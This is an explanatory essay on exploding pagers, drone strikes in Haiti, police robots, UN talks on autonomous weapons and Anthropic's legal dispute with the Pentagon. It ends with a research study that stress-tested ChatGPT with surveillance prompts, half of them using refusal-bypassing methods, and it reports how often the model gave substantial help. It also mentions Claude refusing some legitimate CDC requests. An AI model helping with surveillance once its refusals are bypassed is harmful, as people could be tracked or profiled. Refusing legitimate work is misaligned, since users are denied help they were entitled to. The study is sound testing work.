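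The following month, disguised agents from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, described the operation on American television. They said Mossad had tested the pagers to limit the harm to bystanders. Israel was still releasing details two years later. Israel National News' *Pager plot* (2026) reported on 28 September that more of the background could now be published, ahead of a documentary's American release.

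### How the pagers reached Hezbollah

The operation depended on controlling the supply of one product to one customer. Israel set up a front company in Hungary, which obtained a licence to make pagers under the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese firm. Hezbollah bought 5,000 of them through an intermediary. Because Israel controlled the manufacturing, it did not have to intercept the pagers on their way to Lebanon or alter them one at a time.

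The operation also needed the pagers to go only to Hezbollah. The Mossad agents said they had quoted high prices to put off other buyers attracted by their marketing, and had offered Hezbollah a good price. After delivery, Hezbollah completed the selection by deciding which of its members got a pager. Israel did not have a Lavender score for each victim, and being issued a pager was enough to make someone a target.

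Israel reportedly began planting the radios in 2015 and for nine years used them only to listen to Hezbollah. They were therefore used for both surveillance and killing, though people did the listening and a person ordered the detonation.

The operation's weak point was its reliance on secrecy. Hezbollah reportedly inspected some of the pagers and found nothing, but within months it was becoming suspicious. American officials told the news site Axios that Israel set the pagers off when it did because it feared losing the chance, according to Just Security's *Law of War Questions Raised by Exploding Pagers in Lebanon* (2024). A former Israeli official said Israel had originally planned to save them for the start of an all-out war.

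### Could it happen to an ordinary phone or watch?

Software cannot turn an ordinary phone, watch or pair of glasses into a weapon like the pagers, which exploded because someone had put explosive in them during manufacture. An update can change what a device records and where it sends the recordings, and Meta used updates to put its face recognition code on 50 million phones. Faulty phone batteries sometimes catch fire and can burn people badly, but they are a much less dependable way to hurt someone than a charge designed to explode on command.

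For devices sold to the public, the danger therefore lies in the supply chain and is the same whether the maker is American, Chinese or Taiwanese. The brand on a device is an unreliable guide to who made it. Gold Apollo said it had not made the pagers that carried its brand, and the Japanese company whose name was on the radios thought they were probably counterfeits.

Ordinary buyers have some protection because tampering is harder to keep secret when more devices are altered. Suppose that each altered device has a chance *q* of exposing the secret in a year, perhaps because a repairer opens it or a customs officer inspects it. If there are *N* devices and these chances are independent, the secret survives the year with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ. With *q* at one in a million, it would survive 99.5% of the time for 5,000 pagers, but only about 0.1% of the time for seven million pairs of glasses,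 roughly the number Meta sold in 2025. Hezbollah's suspicions suggest that the true value of *q* was much higher.

This does not protect a person whom a state has already singled out. The Intercept notes that in 1996 Israel killed the Hamas bomb-maker Yahya Ayyash at home in Gaza with a booby-trapped mobile phone. Organisations that order equipment in bulk are also more exposed than someone who buys from a shop, because an attacker can predict where the whole order will go. An army or ministry buying AI glasses for its staff would have good reason to check who really made them.

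It also would not protect people from their own government if the government supplied the devices. Singapore handed out its tracing tokens, and ICE's contractor supplies the ankle monitors. Both are harmless, but a state that issues a compulsory device already controls its manufacture and knows who is wearing it, the two things that Israel worked hardest to arrange. Such a state might not need secrecy. If people could not refuse the freedom tag, the authorities could tell them it was dangerous, and fear of it might account for much of their obedience.

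An AI wearable would also remove the main limitation of the Lebanese attack, which was that Israel could not see who was holding each pager. A device that recognised its wearer's voice or face could confirm who had it before anyone gave an order. Nobody has reported a device that combines such recognition with a means of killing.

### The dispute over booby-traps

Israel, Lebanon and the United States are parties to Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps. Article 7(2) bans booby-traps and certain other devices "in the form of apparently harmless portable objects" that are "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material". If the ban applies, it covers objects held by fighters as well as those held by civilians.

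Brian Finucane, a former legal adviser at the US State Department, finds a strong basis for concluding that Israel broke this rule. In Just Security's *Article 7(2) of Amended Protocol II on Conventional Weapons*, he starts from the treaty's definition of a booby-trap. It covers a device made or adapted to kill or injure that functions unexpectedly "when" a person does something apparently safe. He reads "when" to mean "at the same time as", so the victim need not set the device off, and carrying a pager is an apparently safe act. The treaty's definition of a mine, by contrast, requires a person's presence or contact to cause the explosion.

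Finucane then considers the narrower American reading, under which Article 7(2) forbids mass-produced booby-traps but allows soldiers to turn existing objects into them. He argues that the pagers violate the article even on this reading, because Israel produced thousands of them in a project that took years. Israel also entered no reservation to Article 7(2) when it joined. As an example of what the article prohibits, the Pentagon's own law of war manual cites a communications headset that Italy rigged with explosive in the Second World War.

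Cohen and Shany doubt that the ban applies. If a remote signal alone set off some of the pagers, those may not have been booby-traps. The treaty has a second category for remote-controlled devices, but it covers only devices that are "manually emplaced", and the pagers probably arrived by a shipping service. Cohen and Shany think the treaty may have a gap here.

They also argue that a "harmless" object should mean one with no military use. An early draft, submitted by France, the United Kingdom and two other countries, explicitly excepted military equipment and supplies, and Hezbollah bought the pagers for military communication. Finally, they say that a total ban would leave Article 7(1) with little purpose, since it forbids attaching booby-traps to specific things such as toys, graves and medical facilities.

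Finucane's reading fits the text better. The article that states eventually adopted omits the exception for military equipment, which suggests that they left it out deliberately. Article 7(1) would still matter under a total ban, because it covers improvised traps and non-portable objects, while Article 7(2) covers only portable objects built to explode. The argument about remote triggering, on which no court has ruled, is harder to dismiss because it depends on how "when" is read and on exactly how each pager went off.

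Even if the pagers were not banned as weapons, Israel had to direct the attack at fighters and avoid excessive harm to civilians. Amnesty International concluded that the attacks were indiscriminate and called for them to be investigated as war crimes. The Lieber Institute article defends them by arguing that an army may fire missiles at a military target even if 5 to 10% of them miss, so it might also detonate pagers knowing that civilians held 5 to 10% of them. That would be 250 to 500 of 5,000 pagers.

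The comparison is weaker than it looks because a pager that explodes on a medic's belt has worked as intended, unlike a missile that misses its target. Reuters, as cited by Just Security, reported that Hezbollah gave pagers to medics in its relief services as well as to fighters. But Cohen and Shany are probably right that air strikes on the same commanders in crowded Beirut suburbs would have killed more civilians.

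All these rules on weapons and targeting are part of the law of armed conflict, so Amended Protocol II would not cover a government that rigged its own citizens' devices in peacetime. The stricter peacetime standard for police killings would apply instead, and detonating thousands of devices at once could hardly meet it.

### The implant

On 30 October 2007, an inventor in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, applied for a German patent on a chip to be implanted under a person's skin. The patent office published the application in May 2009. According to The Local's *Saudi files for ‘killer’ tracking chip patent*, the chip would send encrypted radio signals so that satellites could track the person. An alternative model could release poison into anyone who became a security risk. Fox News reported that the poison was cyanide.

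The inventor wanted to track fugitives, terrorists, political opponents, people who broke residence or work-permit rules, foreign workers who ran away from their sponsors, and pilgrims. The Local described the pilgrims as Saudis who failed to come home, but the German abstract, quoted in Barth's Notes' *“Anti-Jihadists” Seize on Saudi “Killer Chip” Story* (2009), refers to visitors who stay in Saudi Arabia after a pilgrimage. Barth's Notes found nothing in the application about which of these people should get the poison model.

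A spokeswoman for the patent office told The Local that the application was still pending but would "probably" fail, because German law does not allow patents on inventions that violate public order or good morals. Fox News and others reported this as if the office had already refused the patent. By then, the inventor's law firm had withdrawn from the case.

A patent lets its owner prevent others from using an invention, so refusing one would not have stopped anyone, including governments, from building the implant. There is no evidence that anyone built one or that any state backed the idea. Barth's Notes points out that the inventor applied as a private person, which would be odd for someone working for the Saudi government.

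The chip also would not help the authorities find people already on the run, because they would have to catch a fugitive before they could implant it. It would suit people already under the state's control, such as prisoners or foreign workers arriving at an airport. Barth's Notes doubts that anyone could make the implant safe from injury or stray electronic signals. If one in 100,000 implants released its poison by mistake each year, a country that implanted 50 million people would kill 500 of them annually.

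A state able to implant a chip in someone could also imprison or shoot them on the spot. A poison implant would let the state release that person and kill them later, without sending an officer who might refuse. An armed drone can also kill from a distance, and the victim does not have to wear a device.

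## Armed drones in Haiti and police robots in San Francisco

Haiti's government has used explosive drones against criminal gangs in the capital since March 2025, killing more than 1,200 people in less than eleven months. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let the police kill with remote-controlled robots, then reversed the decision a week later. Both cases concern domestic enforcement, where police rather than soldiers normally use force. People steer the machines in both, and nobody has reported a link between either case and data from AI wearables.

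### Who flies the drones in Haiti

The drones are quadcopters, small aircraft with four rotors, and they carry explosives. The pilot steers the drone until it explodes, watching the view from it through a closed headset, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026), an Italian report from the capital, Port-au-Prince. Nearly 200 foreign contractors work with some Haitian police officers in a unit that people call the Task Force.

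The contractors work for Vectus Global, a private company led by Erik Prince, a former US Navy SEAL. Prince earlier founded Blackwater, the security company whose guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in 2007. The US ambassador to Haiti confirmed that the Haitian government had signed a contract with Vectus for drones and "experienced fighters", according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. The US State Department licensed the work.

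Haiti's prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, controls the task force, but his government has not disclosed its mandate or members. The public therefore cannot tell who chooses the targets or how much evidence they need. Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes including 60 civilians* (2026) describes controllers tracking suspects on live video. In its statement *Haiti*, Amnesty International has asked the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what law. Nobody has reported that the task force uses phone data or a suspicion score like Lavender's, so the drone's camera and the people watching its video seem to perform the functions of the first four links.

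Hiring foreigners may also make refusals less likely, even without AI, because a foreign contractor probably would not know anyone in the street below, while a local officer might.

### How many of the dead were gang members

Human Rights Watch, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The dead included 17 children and 43 adults who apparently belonged to no criminal group, according to ICTJ's *Human Rights Watch Details Deaths and Injuries of Police Drone Attacks* (2026). Together they make up about 5% of the total. The strikes injured another 738 people, at least 49 of them civilians.

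The true share of civilians could be much higher. Human Rights Watch found 60 victims who seemed to have no part in the gangs, but that does not prove the other 1,183 were members. Victims' relatives and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians. Gang members have an interest in saying so, but relatives may know things that a count based on outside sources would miss. If 200 of the dead were civilians, their share would be 16%. Reuters reported that the UN office in Haiti had also recorded dozens of civilian deaths and injuries.

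One attack killed ten people who were not gang members, nine of them children aged 3 to 12. Children had gathered for a gift distribution that a gang had organised, according to NewsOne's *Why is Haiti using explosive drones against gangs* (2026). The pilot's live view of the street did not prevent these deaths. The deadliest operation killed 57 people.

The strikes became more frequent. Human Rights Watch recorded 29 operations from August to October 2025 and 57 from November to 21 January, a slightly shorter period. More than 40% of all the deaths occurred after 1 December, or about 500 in 52 days. The average operation killed 8.8 people. Il Post compares this with Ukraine, where a similar drone usually kills one person, and suggests that Haiti's crowded neighbourhoods explain the difference. Some operations may also have used more than one drone, which would lower the number of deaths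 per drone.

Human Rights Watch's detailed count ends in January. Il Post reported on 2 December 2026 that the killings had continued since then but had slowed recently, because gangs had left some of the central districts that the task force attacked most often. Salvadoran troops, who arrived in late October, have brought their own explosive drones. A third force, which the UN authorised to suppress the gangs, says it uses drones only for reconnaissance.

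### Policing or war?

The Haitian government hired the contractors to fight gangs that control large parts of the country. Hürriyet Daily News' *Civilians killed by Haiti gov't drone strikes* reports UN figures showing that gangs held 90% of the capital and killed nearly 6,000 people in 2025, almost five times as many as the drones killed in the period Human Rights Watch studied. Police could not easily make arrests in gang-held districts, so the government has a stronger case for using military weapons than most governments would.

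Human Rights Watch nevertheless considers some of the strikes to be apparent extrajudicial killings, meaning deliberate killings by the state without any legal process. It examined videos of the strikes and traced four of them to Port-au-Prince. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026) reports that they showed attacks on people who did not appear to be acting violently. Four videos are too few to establish how common this was. But under the peacetime rules for police, officers could not lawfully target even a known gang member who was just walking down a street.

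The government could argue that the fighting has become an armed conflict, so the looser rules of war apply. It has kept the task force's mandate secret, and so has avoided saying publicly which set of rules its pilots follow.

The military benefit is also uncertain. In March, Reuters' *1200 people dead as Haitian security forces ramp up targeting of gangs* (2026) reported that the gangs had expanded and that the authorities had not captured any major leader. A cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had since helped the police take a mountain post near Kenscoff, an area where gangs killed 164 civilians in July and August. He doubted that the police and soldiers had enough people to hold the districts they had recently taken. The gangs retreated from parts of the centre around the time the Salvadoran troops arrived, so the drones may not be the only reason for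 the retreat.

### The San Francisco vote

American police had killed someone with a robot before San Francisco debated the idea. In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas shot dead five police officers and then held out for hours inside a college building. Officers killed him by sending in a bomb disposal robot carrying an explosive and detonating it next to him. They knew who he was and what he had done, and an officer controlled the robot throughout.

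The San Francisco debate began with AB 481, a California law that requires police to list their military equipment and explain how they use it, according to Symon's *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots* (2022). On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with the several robots they owned, in extreme circumstances and to save lives. International Business Times' *San Francisco votes ban use forceful killer police robots* reports that the robots would have been remote-controlled and that only high-ranking officers could have authorised such an attack.

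In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), Police Chief William Scott called this a "last resort option" and pointed to the growth of mass violence. A robot can approach a gunman without putting an officer in his line of fire. Supporters complained after the reversal that the supervisors did not care about officers' lives.

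Opponents warned that the policy would militarise and automate policing. Supervisor Dean Preston said the city should be reducing police violence instead of giving officers "new tools to kill people". Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reported that his colleague Gordon Mar changed sides because he had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent the policy would set for other cities.

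Keeping officers at a safe distance also removes a common police justification for killing, the danger to the officer who fired. An officer steering a robot from another room is not in that danger and usually has more time to think, so only a threat to other people could justify detonating the robot. In Dallas, the gunman was still armed and had said he wanted to kill more officers, but few standoffs are so clear.

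On 6 December the supervisors temporarily banned lethal robots and sent the question back to a committee. Associated Press' *Amid outcry, San Francisco pauses on ‘killer police robots’* (2022) described the vote as unanimous, while San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now* (2022) put it at 8 to 3. The supervisors could still allow lethal robots in limited cases later.

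The ban covered only San Francisco. American courts generally judge whether deadly force was reasonable in the circumstances, whatever weapon the police used, so a department elsewhere may not need a special law to kill a suspect with a robot, as Dallas police did. AB 481 requires California's local governments to review their police equipment policies every year, which gives police a regular chance to ask again for permission to use robots this way. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters approved Proposition E, which gave the police more freedom to use drones and surveillance cameras but did not authorise them to kill with robots.

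### What would make the killing automatic

In Haiti, people look for a target, judge who it is, steer the drone and decide whether to kill. Software would have to do all of this before the drone could act on a ministry's target list by itself.

Steering is the easiest task to automate. Some drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine can already follow a target on their own after a pilot has chosen and marked it, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Software can also detect a person in a picture, but identifying that person is much harder.

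Suppose a drone searches a city for one man by his face, and its software wrongly matches one passer-by in 1,000. If it attacks the first match, and 1,000 other people would pass its camera before he does, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. The drone would have to achieve this while moving and often filming people from above, which is much harder than comparing sharp photographs of volunteers.

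An AI wearable would remove most of this difficulty. If the man's glasses reported their position, the drone could fly straight to them and compare one face with one stored picture, as ICE's check-in app does. At the same error rate, a stranger who had borrowed the glasses would have one chance in 1,000 of passing as their owner. The face check would also prevent most mix-ups of the kind that borrowed phones caused in Gaza. But it would not protect a man who was on the list by mistake, because the drone would still identify him correctly.

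The last step is to let the drone kill without human approval. A government could do this by changing a setting so that the drone detonates, instead of alerting a pilot, when the match score passes a threshold. This change would be trivial to engineer compared with the rest of the system, so once the other parts work, the rule that a human must approve each attack would be easy to remove.

No public evidence shows that an armed system has found and killed a named person without an operator. Many of the parts exist separately, such as Chinese police robots that can follow a wanted person and drones in Haiti that can kill one. Reliability remains a serious obstacle. Anthropic, an AI company that refuses to supply its models for fully autonomous weapons, said in early 2026 that the most advanced AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. A government that cared little about killing the wrong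 people might not wait for the technology to improve.

### What the UN talks cover

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose Amended Protocol II restricts booby-traps. The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one government can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on a draft called the "rolling text".

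GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. A drone that hunted people on a list written by ministry officials would therefore fit the description. Haiti's drones and the Dallas robot would not, because people operated them.

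The draft would ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the others. States would have to limit the kinds of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure people could switch the weapons off in time.

At the March 2026 session the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that the text had lost important paragraphs, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia told the same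 meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the experts' report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The Review Conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November, after talks through the night, without starting those negotiations. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported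 a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". It commits states to drafting an instrument, which the previous mandate did not, but governments would be free to ignore a non-binding text.

Police use is largely outside these talks. The December 2025 draft mentions neither policing nor human rights law, and most of its rules concern attacks in an armed conflict. It required human control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular" the law of war, which left some room for human rights law. When the chair presented the final version in September, he described that requirement more narrowly, as covering international law "applicable in armed conflict". The CCW, as amended in 2001, does not apply to riots or isolated acts of violence. The rules could cover an autonomous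 drone in Haiti if the fighting there counts as an armed conflict, but not one that killed a dissident in a peaceful city.

*A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, found "critical gaps" on human rights in an earlier draft. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross also calls for such a ban in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December.

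A ban of this kind could indirectly protect people from their own police if it stopped states from making or buying the weapons at all. The December draft would not do this, because it restricts states from making or buying only those weapons that cannot be used lawfully in war. An army could lawfully own a drone that recognised enemy commanders by their faces, and the interior ministry could borrow it.

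## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons

Governments can weaken the laws and treaties they write to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons, but a company that supplies the AI can set its own limits. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of Defense use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a risk to national security in response. Anthropic challenged the label in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

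### The demand for "all lawful uses"

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

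In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. Meanwhile, on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

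Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

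### Who should set the limits?

Anthropic argues that AI can combine records the government may lawfully buy, such as phone locations, into a profile of anyone. Courts have not settled whether agencies need a warrant for such purchases. Until now, the labour required has limited what agencies could do with the records. If an analyst needed one working day to build a profile, profiling a town of 100,000 people would take them 400 years. Software that did the analyst's job would remove that limit without any change in the law. Amodei wrote in an email to the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

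His main objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. As models improved, that objection would weaken but the surveillance problem would get worse. Anthropic is a party to the case and benefits commercially from a reputation for caution. But it told the court that the Pentagon's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, which suggests the refusal was more than marketing.

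The Pentagon responds that a contractor should not decide what a government may lawfully do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If so, an officer facing an attack might have had to wait for the company's response.

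The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) says a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but the military faces real uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

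The principle is a good one because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company able to veto surveillance could also veto the defence of an ally. Its weakness is that "lawful" use could still include autonomous weapons and surveillance using bought data, since no treaty bans the weapons and the law on bought data is unsettled. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal also depends on what counts as mass surveillance, and government lawyers would be the first to decide whether combining millions of bought records qualifies.

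### The designation and the lawsuits

On 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

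The law that Hegseth cited in the letter defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In his memo supporting the designation, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government's lawyers then argued that the company might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

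Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026) describes the five claims in the California lawsuit, including retaliation for protected speech and a lack of fair procedure. Anthropic filed the other case, which concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, directly with the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

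Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which suspended Trump's order and Hegseth's measures while the California case continued. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reported. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

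The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

### Two courts, two answers

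On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand and had misused the supply chain law.

Lin relied heavily on what officials had done, writing that their actions did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he declared it a threat. Michael had kept negotiating with a company he described as hostile. The government was also discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, in sensitive work.

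Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that the government's lawyers had argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect as it would hardware. That worry is reasonable but applies to every company's models. Lin's order records that the government conceded this, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the only reason for singling the company out.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way, two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations,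 and that it rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that enforces its restrictions in an "honest and upfront" way is not the kind of risk the law allows the government to blacklist.

The majority is right that a military needs tools that work on command. That is a good reason to buy another model, but a weaker one for applying a law about supply chain threats to a company that stated its limits openly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and creates uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

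On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that an appeal was likely, and ABC News reported in September that Lin's ruling remained in effect.

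For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling still blocks Trump's order to the other agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Neither court ruled on whether the government may use AI to profile Americans from bought records, or whether it may let a machine choose whom to kill. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. She protected Anthropic's right to speak about its limits but did not decide whether setting them is itself protected speech.

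### Another supplier within hours

Huamani reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon a few hours after the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI's published account of the agreement describes limits on the same two subjects, mass domestic surveillance and autonomous targeting. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports that the company tries to enforce these limits through the contract and by running its models only in the cloud. The cloud requirement is a technical limit because a model on distant servers would be of little use to a drone that had lost its radio link.

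Oddly, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI on the subjects over which it had just blacklisted Anthropic. One explanation is that OpenAI's limits were weaker. Amodei took this view in a leaked internal memo, where he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was writing about his main competitor on the day he lost the Pentagon's business. Another explanation is that Anthropic's public criticism had angered officials more than its terms had, which fits Lin's findings. Both could be true. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

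A refusal by one company stops a government only if every other capable supplier refuses too. Suppose there are *n* suppliers and each refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − *r*ⁿ. With five suppliers that each refuse 80% of the time, the government has a 67% chance of finding a willing one. Even if each refuses 95% of the time, the chance is 23%.

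In practice, companies' decisions influence one another. A company that has watched a competitor lose government work has a reason to agree, and trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. Solidarity could instead lead companies to refuse, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A government can also avoid asking any company by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers.

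Anthropic's refusal still had some effect. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so a refusal can delay a project while officials switch suppliers. The refusal also made public a contract clause that the two sides had been negotiating in private.

### What a contract can prevent

Anthropic could not have enforced its limits even if the Pentagon had accepted them. Lin's order describes them as purely contractual. The government version of Claude gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the requests. It also cannot shut the model down, so it could only have declined to supply the next one. If an analyst had used Claude to profile a million Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak. Microsoft likewise acted against Israel's Unit 8200 only after journalists had reported what the unit stored on Microsoft's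 servers, although Microsoft was able to switch off the service.

This evidence weakens the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. It also weakens Anthropic's argument, because it means the two limits protected Americans only as far as officials chose to keep their word.

Anthropic's limits were also narrow. The ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans, and the same terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. The ban on autonomous warfare applied only to weapons that act without a person. An American system built like Lavender might have broken neither rule, because Lavender scored the residents of a foreign territory and an officer approved each name, if only after a 20-second review.

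The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which supported Anthropic in court, considers company policy an inadequate safeguard. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomes Lin's ruling but complains that Congress has left Americans' privacy to "the whims of private companies". EFF objects to a few powerful people deciding in closed contract negotiations how far the state may watch the public, and wants Congress to write privacy protections into law.

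EFF's argument also answers the Pentagon's strongest point, because if Congress banned the government from profiling Americans with purchased data, elected representatives would have set the limit. The ban would also apply whichever model the government used. A company's policy is a weaker limit, since a chief executive can quickly abandon it and a new owner may not support it. But Congress has had years to pass such a law and has not. Until it does, a company's refusal may be the only limit on some uses, so it is still worth having.

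### Asking ChatGPT for help with surveillance

A company can also train its model to refuse certain requests. This safeguard does not depend on the customer keeping a promise, but it can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

Hussain tested how far ChatGPT refuses to help with surveillance. The study used 110 prompts in seven categories, based on earlier research into AI risks and reports of real surveillance systems. Half were plain requests an ordinary user might type, and half used known methods of bypassing refusals. The researchers submitted them through ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 and read every answer to judge whether it gave substantial help.

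| Category | What the prompts concerned | Prompts | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | Camera networks, biometric checkpoints, hidden sensors | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Individual targeting | Profiling, locating or unmasking a person | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Surveillance code | Programs for face recognition or monitoring messages | 17 | 11 (65%) |
| Disinformation and censorship | Fabricated content, influence campaigns | 18 | 8 (44%) |
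| Privacy inference | Guessing health, politics or immigration status | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Autonomous surveillance planning | Automated scoring, alerts and penalties | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Cross-cutting | Systems combining several of these | 12 | 11 (92%) |

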